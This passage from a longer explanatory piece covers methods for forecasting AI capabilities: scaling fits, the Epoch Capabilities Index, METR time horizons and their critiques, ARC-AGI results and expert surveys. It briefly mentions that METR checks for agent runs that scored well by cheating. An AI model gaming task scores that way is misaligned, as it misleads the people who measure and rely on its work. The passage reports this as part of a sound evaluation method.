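Even with a perfect measure of loss, a forecaster would not know which abilities to expect. Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. These observations were made after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

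Pachocki also forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear as losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February 2026, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months. OpenAI can easily check when its models reach that range, but nobody will be able to score the prediction about capabilities because it doesn't name any.

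## Predicting scores from fits across many models

Researchers outside the leading laboratories can rarely afford to train a series of small models, but they can look up published scores for hundreds of existing models. Developers use different data and methods, so two models trained with the same computing power may differ widely in ability. Most forecasters therefore use an input such as computing power to predict a model's general ability, then use that ability to predict its test score.

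### How the method works

The forecast has three steps:

1. Reduce each model's scores on several benchmarks to one number, its ability S.
2. Fit a straight line that relates S to the logarithm of training computing power, or to the release date.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates S to the score on the target test.

With the release date t as the input, the two fits are:

S = c × t + d

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × S + b)))

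Under the second formula, the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), equal a × S + b, which is a straight line in S.

Suppose the best model had an ability of 0 at the start of 2024 and 1 at the start of 2025, and that these two models scored 12% and 27% on a test. Those scores are log-odds of about −2 and −1, so each unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds. If ability keeps rising by one unit a year, it will reach 3 at the start of 2027, which gives log-odds of 1 and a score of 73%. But if developers find a better training method and ability rises by two units a year from 2025, the score will be 95%. The forecast of 73% would then be 22 points too low, even though the S-curve was right, because ability rose faster than the line in step 2.

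### Tests on existing models

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) left out the measure of ability and fitted S-curves relating scores directly to computing power, using models from several developers. Because some of these models had been trained on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, Owen replaced each model's computing power with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), the fits could predict aggregate performance on BIG-bench but not performance on individual tasks.

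In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) derived a measure of ability from the benchmark scores of 77 models in 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture most of the variation between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

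Within each family, ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power:

S = θ × ln(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power. The curve from ability to test score is the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to all the models at once.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and much better than predictions from computing power alone. On two arithmetic tasks, too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores, which would have made the prediction trivial,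 so the researchers lowered the limit on those models' computing power to a quarter of its original value.

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. The predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a fit to old data, although four months is a short time and the predictions still depended on each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks.

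That requirement limits what the method can forecast. Ruan and colleagues used models that scored over 10 points lower than GPT-4 to predict its scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. But they already had GPT-4's results on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they showed that someone who knows a model's general ability can predict its score on another test. A forecaster in 2022, before GPT-4 existed, would also have needed to predict that general ability.

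Pimpale and colleagues tested the full prediction, from input to final score. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group's scores using curves fitted to all the groups before it. They graded only predictions for the leading models, on six benchmarks. To measure ability, they tried both the first principal component and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

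| Measure of ability | Typical error from computing power | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| First principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Once the fit included a measure of ability, forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on computing power, possibly because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. The differences are uncertain because there were few leading models to test the forecasts on. Some test periods lasted only two months, so errors may be larger than 8 to 10 points for forecasts made a year ahead.

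### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings for their actual forecasts, because both were public for almost every leading model. They forecast scores for agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Their scaffold was simple, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

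The researchers therefore made one forecast for simple agents and another for the best agents. They made only a single forecast for RE-Bench because they had scores for just eight models, which METR had tested without much effort to improve the scaffold.

| Benchmark | Simple agents, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Date of a high score | 95% range for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
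| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best agents. For simple agents, the researchers expected scores of 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028 and on Cybench in June 2027.

The SWE-bench Verified forecast can be checked early against scores from mid-2025. A straight line in log-odds from 62% at the end of 2024 to the forecast 87% in January 2026 passes through about 77% in mid-2025. The best score at that point was 74.5%, a pace ratio of about 0.8 in log-odds. This suggests that the forecast was about right or slightly too high halfway through the period, but the comparison is rough because the researchers' fitted curve need not pass through the 62% point.

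This is surprising, since Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became common. One possible explanation is that their fit for the best agents combined results from the simple scaffold with results from public leaderboards. If newer models were more likely to have a well-tuned scaffold, some of the improvement that seemed to come from better models came from better scaffolds, which made the curve too steep.

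AI Digest's survey asked about the same three benchmarks at the end of 2025, so its resolutions can also be used to grade the January forecasts. But developers usually publish scores from well-tuned agents, which can only test the forecasts for the best agents. To grade the forecasts for simple agents, someone would have to run the leading models of January 2026 with the original scaffold and its limits.

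The stated uncertainty varies a lot between benchmarks. The range for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, which is reasonable for a fit to eight models but of little use for planning, because the range would contain the true date under very different views of how fast AI is improving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasts based on a fixed set of benchmarks run into trouble when models reach the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join old and new benchmarks into one long series, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The basic formula is:

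Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Models do not all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark puts both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not include dates or computing power in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

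The ability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years gave a forecast of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues converted this forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% range 2.6 to 30 weeks).

The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index, so the projected trend was about 13 points a year.

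### Why averages are easier to predict

This is partly because errors cancel out. If forecasts for 100 tasks are each wrong by about 20 points in unrelated directions, the forecast for their average will be wrong by only about 2 points.

Forecasts for single tasks can also be very sensitive to small errors in predicted ability. If a new model's ability is half a unit higher than forecast, its score on a task with a steep curve (α = 6) may be 95% instead of 50%. An average over tasks of many difficulties rises more gradually, since some tasks are nearly solved while scores on others have barely started to improve. With α = 1, the same error would give a score of 62% instead of 50%.

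Models also have different strengths, so a prediction based on overall ability can be wrong for a particular kind of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. More recently, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering alone (164 to 167).

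Another problem is that few models do well yet on new, difficult benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. If it does, a forecaster who relied on it would predict progress on those tests later than it happens.

### What a new training method does to the fit

Averaging does not remove an error that all the tasks share, and a new training method can cause such an error. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from just before that release and found that the forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast.

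The size of the error depends on which models are included in the fit. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models, using data from September 2026. The line for other models rises by 6 points a year and reaches about 138 when extended to August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month. This error is much larger than the one Ho and colleagues describe, even though the line includes models released as late as February 2025.

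Ho and colleagues also tried to identify when progress sped up. Their best estimate was April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, with the pace rising by 90%, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It cautioned that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

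The evidence for an acceleration was weaker than it appears from these figures. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data, a factor of 1.95, was also just below their threshold of 2.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stronger case by using four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, including the index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

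The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

A new training method can therefore make general ability rise faster than the line in step 2 predicts. It may also improve some skills much more than others, in which case the old curve from ability to test score will be wrong too. Forecasters can correct the line fairly quickly by refitting it once several new models are out. The curve is harder to correct because they need new scores on each test they care about.

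Drawing two lines is also much easier in hindsight. In September 2024, a forecaster had only o1-preview and o1-mini as evidence, and could not have known whether they marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### The index in 2026

The projection from late 2025 can be compared with the models that have set records since. The forecasts below start from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and add 13 points a year. These forecasts closely match the line Ho and colleagues drew to 2028.

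| Model | Release | Forecast | Actual | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 | 1.5 |

For ten months the projection was very good, with progress only slightly faster than forecast. It had the advantage of starting after reasoning models arrived, so most of the data behind the recent trend already included them. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored more than seven points above the projection. Even the top of Ho and colleagues' range for the trend, equivalent to about 16 points a year, gives a score of only 170.

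Epoch AI's newer trend for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, also gave too low a forecast. For 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its central forecast was about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2, the index rose about twice as much as forecast.

It is hard to be more exact because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in the meantime. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Some scores have moved further. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has 166 points in Lee and 169 in Bogaart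 and colleagues. Even a 1-point revision could put Fable 5.2 clearly inside or clearly outside the forecast range.

An S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so whoever fits one has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice of replacement affects the new index. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most scores near 100%.

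Bogaart and colleagues say AI may now be speeding up AI research, but they stress that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. A forecaster at the end of 2026 is in much the same position as one in September 2024, with a model well above the old line and too few later models to fit a new line.

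## Trend lines over time

Extending a trend line over time requires no information about how developers train their models and no theory of why progress happens. But it assumes that the combined causes of past growth will carry on at the same rate. For a quantity that doubles every T months:

Value after m months = starting value × 2^(m/T)

Errors in the estimated doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, a doubling time of seven months gives 35-fold growth, while one of four months gives 512-fold growth.

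### Training compute after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early example, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles about every two years, computing power would have grown 7-fold.

OpenAI advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018 "as long as this trend continues". It attached no date or probability to the trend, so we can't give the analysis a Brier score. But we can check the growth rate the trend implied, which was that the largest training runs would grow 11.5-fold every year.

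GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, estimated from its size and the length of its training text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from July 2024, took about 440,000. Training compute therefore grew 120-fold in 50 months, compared with 27,000-fold on the 2018 trend line. It doubled 6.9 times against a forecast of 14.7, or 0.47 times the forecast pace. Other companies may have had larger training runs than Meta's in 2024, but a run ten times as large would still have been more than 20 times below the trend line.

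The trend line could hardly have lasted, because the computing power would have become too expensive. Even if its price halves every two years, the cost of the largest run rises about eightfold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, the largest in 2024 would cost roughly $280 billion. Carey (2018) was already asking in July of that year, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast.

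Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not have shown what the resulting models could do. The best-known trend line of recent years is an attempt to measure their capabilities directly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. They wanted a measure of ability in units that people understand, so they rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Their first set combined RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 new short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

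1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. Pay professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI.
3. Take the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where no reliable timing exists, use an estimate.
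4. Run the AI agent six times on each task, and check for runs that got a good score by cheating.
5. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

At p = 50% the left side is 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at one hour, which is the model's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

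The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

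METR also publishes 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone relying on a model's work, but they add less evidence than they seem to. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that the curve used to estimate horizons has only two parameters, so the data cannot set its top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks may therefore receive a lower 80% horizon without getting any worse at easy ones.

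In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and METR later put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months.

### Testing the two rates

These two rates give quite different forecasts, and a year was enough to tell them apart. The table starts both lines in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and uses METR's revised figure of 60 minutes for that model. The 95% ranges show the uncertainty in each measurement.

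| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

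All four models were above both lines. The seven-month forecast was below every model's 95% range, though only by a few minutes for o3, while the four-month forecast was always within the range. By February 2026 the horizon had doubled about 3.6 times. The seven-month line gives 1.6 doublings, a pace ratio of 2.2, and the four-month line gives 2.9, a ratio of about 1.3.

The four tests are not independent because the models attempted mostly the same tasks. If those tasks happened to suit recent models, every measurement would be too high. The starting value is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 32 to 106 minutes. If the true value were at the top of that range, even the seven-month line would reach 5.5 hours by February 2026, which is just inside the range for Claude Opus 4.6.

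METR had also changed its tasks partway through the year. This made little difference to the start of the line, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes on the old tasks and 60 on the new ones. It may have made more difference to the end, since GPT-5's horizon rose 55% with the change. METR never published a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on the old tasks. If that model's horizon rose by the same percentage, it would have been nearer 8 hours on the old tasks, still far above the seven-month forecast.

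The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take it literally, but it made her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 look much too conservative.

Some people had expected an even faster rise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. The actual horizon was well under half that. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The next two record models were both above a trend line that doubled every 135 days, though his estimate was a fair reading of the data at the time.

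### New tasks, new slopes

METR revised its measurements in January 2026 because the best models were running out of tasks they could not do. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models.

The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because the oldest models kept their old scores. The recent trend became steeper:

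| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models had not changed, but the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This made the trend line steeper, since the GPT-4 models are the older ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It switched its testing software at the same time, which had only a small effect.

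The table also shows how much a forecast depends on where the forecaster starts the trend line. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The projected horizon a year later would be 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days, and about 90 hours with 89 days.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next measurements on 20 November 2026, using a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

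If a working week is 40 hours, the result is close to the 37 hours that the middle trend gives. The March 2025 line with a four-month doubling time was just as accurate. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at that rate, so the line reaches 40 hours in November 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, it reaches 40 hours in early 2028. These comparisons are rough because METR changed the tasks again and a "working week" is a loose figure, but the seven-month line was more than a year late.

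For the update, METR also tested models on work in which success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend line fitted to checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do less checkable work, such as choosing a research direction. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more open-ended tests and wanted much more work of this kind.

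### Do other tasks follow the same line?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the time-horizon method to other benchmarks, including scientific questions, computer use and self-driving. The result from any one benchmark was noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. The horizons differed widely between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

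Nathan Witkin, who had attacked the original measure in January 2026 in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, was not persuaded. He replied there that many of the human times for the other tasks were guesses, that those tasks were just as unrealistic, and that the leading laboratories were training their models hard for all of these benchmarks. Trend lines with the same slope only weakly support each other if the same error affects them all.

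*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) separately estimated a trend on WeirdML, the one measure of four on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It covers the benchmark's 17 problems and ten record-setting models, with time horizons ranging from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months (95% range 3.8 to 5.8). Nobody had timed people on these problems, so the benchmark's developer asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical researcher would need. His own estimates for three of the problems were three to eight times shorter. Correcting for this lowered all the horizons but increased the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

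That is evidence for a doubling time of less than seven months, based on different tasks and a different way of estimating human times. It also showed a problem with the idea of a single horizon, because GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for high scores than for low ones. A clever insight and a large amount of routine code might each take a person a day, but the routine code may be far easier for an AI.

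In some domains, how long a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite METR's own results on video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a wide range of labour-market tasks. In cases like these, the time horizon may still rise over time, but it would not show which tasks a model can do.

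The tasks are also cleaner than most work. METR gives people and models all the information they need, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. METR's studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a program checking part of it.

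In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate each model's 80% horizon on METR's scale, and compared the estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. The estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap would not be a serious problem for a trend line. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would follow the benchmark about 18 months later. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations, which would mean the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this. If the difference lasts, it will count against using METR's slope to forecast work inside companies, even if the slope still holds on METR's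 tasks.

### Uncertain human times

METR's time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, and METR did not measure all of these times. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks as using an expert's estimate instead of measured times. The share is far higher for long tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set.

Errors in recorded task times distort a forecast's growth rate when they differ between short and long tasks. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. But if only the long tasks have this error, the measured horizon might rise from one hour to 16 hours in a year when the true horizon rose from one hour to eight. That is four doublings instead of three, so the forecaster would use a doubling time of three months instead of the correct four.

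*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this uncertainty could change the results. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the average as exact. The new analysis accounted for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves changed more. Their ranges became 14% wider, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times of those who succeed suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date of any milestone by a little over four months.

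This check could not test for one possible bias because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and true progress would have been faster than the line shows.

### Running out of hard tasks

The curve gives a reliable 50% point only if the data include tasks on both sides of it. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in the slope move it a long way. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The top of the range for its 50% point was therefore 66 hours, more than five times the central estimate.

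The uncertainty in METR's estimates had been growing. With the old tasks, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was from under two hours to more than 20. A reader commenting on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) complained that there was too little data for reliable conclusions. The tasks METR added in January lowered the top of that range from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Saturation also makes the results depend more on statistical choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in a setting that keeps its fitted curves from becoming too steep. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nobody could check the extrapolations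 against a new measurement until November, when METR published its next one.

Longer tasks may not solve the problem completely. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months or years can be split up too, though less neatly. If an AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other AIs can divide a large project into pieces of that size, its time horizon might no longer be a useful measure. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested rating tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

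### What shape is the line?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks.

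Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. To check their version, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted success on the fifth. Their central estimates beat the standard method on all 12 scores they tried, including versions of the Brier score. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The forecasts from February 2025 onwards start at an hour, above the flat stretch, so this correction changes them little.

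Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's fits do not use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to rise in a steady line. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's graph may be a good record of ability even where its labels in hours are wrong. But the pattern may not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a small improvement in the models could greatly lengthen the horizon.

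In its 2025 paper, METR found that steady doubling fitted the trend from 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the later data and found that they did about equally well, though their forecasts differ greatly.

Suppose one trend line doubles every four months, and another starts at the same rate but takes 10% less time for each new doubling, the kind of acceleration *AI 2027* built into its scenario. After one year, the second line is ahead by a factor of only 1.3, far too little to detect with uncertainty ranges as wide as METR's. It is ahead by a factor of 6 or 7 after two years and several thousand after three. The record so far therefore supports extending METR's line at the recent rate for a year or so, but is of little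 use for forecasting the third year.

### Tests with no line to extend

When the best models all score near zero on a benchmark, forecasters have no trend to fit. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

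The change was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player explores small game-like environments without instructions. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

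That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A forecast of 75% for November would have been too low, about right or too high, depending on which of these three results it was compared with.

A forecaster in March might have applied the trend from the older test, ARC-AGI-2, to ARC-AGI-3. The log-odds of the best ARC-AGI-2 score rose by about 0.37 a month between May 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, a model that starts at 1% on ARC-AGI-3 would reach only 16% after eight months. This forecast is much too low, even though it relies on hindsight by including the ARC-AGI-2 result from November. In March, ARC-AGI-3's own scores could support only a forecast of no change, which was wrong by 78 points on the standard setup.

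## Surveys and standing panels of experts

Forecasters have mostly relied on surveys of AI researchers to predict when AI would do things like write a hit song, fold laundry or solve a famous problem in mathematics. Nobody in 2016 could have plotted a trend line for these tasks. The best-known series of surveys began that year, so many of the dates researchers predicted have now passed.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

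AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Their invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all from two of those conferences. The 2016 survey drew on the same two and had a somewhat higher response rate, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

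A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this bias, the organisers kept the 2023 invitation vague and offered most people $50. They also checked which groups had replied, and found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Those who did respond expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If they do, the field as a whole expected even slower progress than the published dates suggest.

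For each task, respondents estimated when it would become "feasible" for one of the best-resourced laboratories. Half of them gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then combined the answers in three steps:

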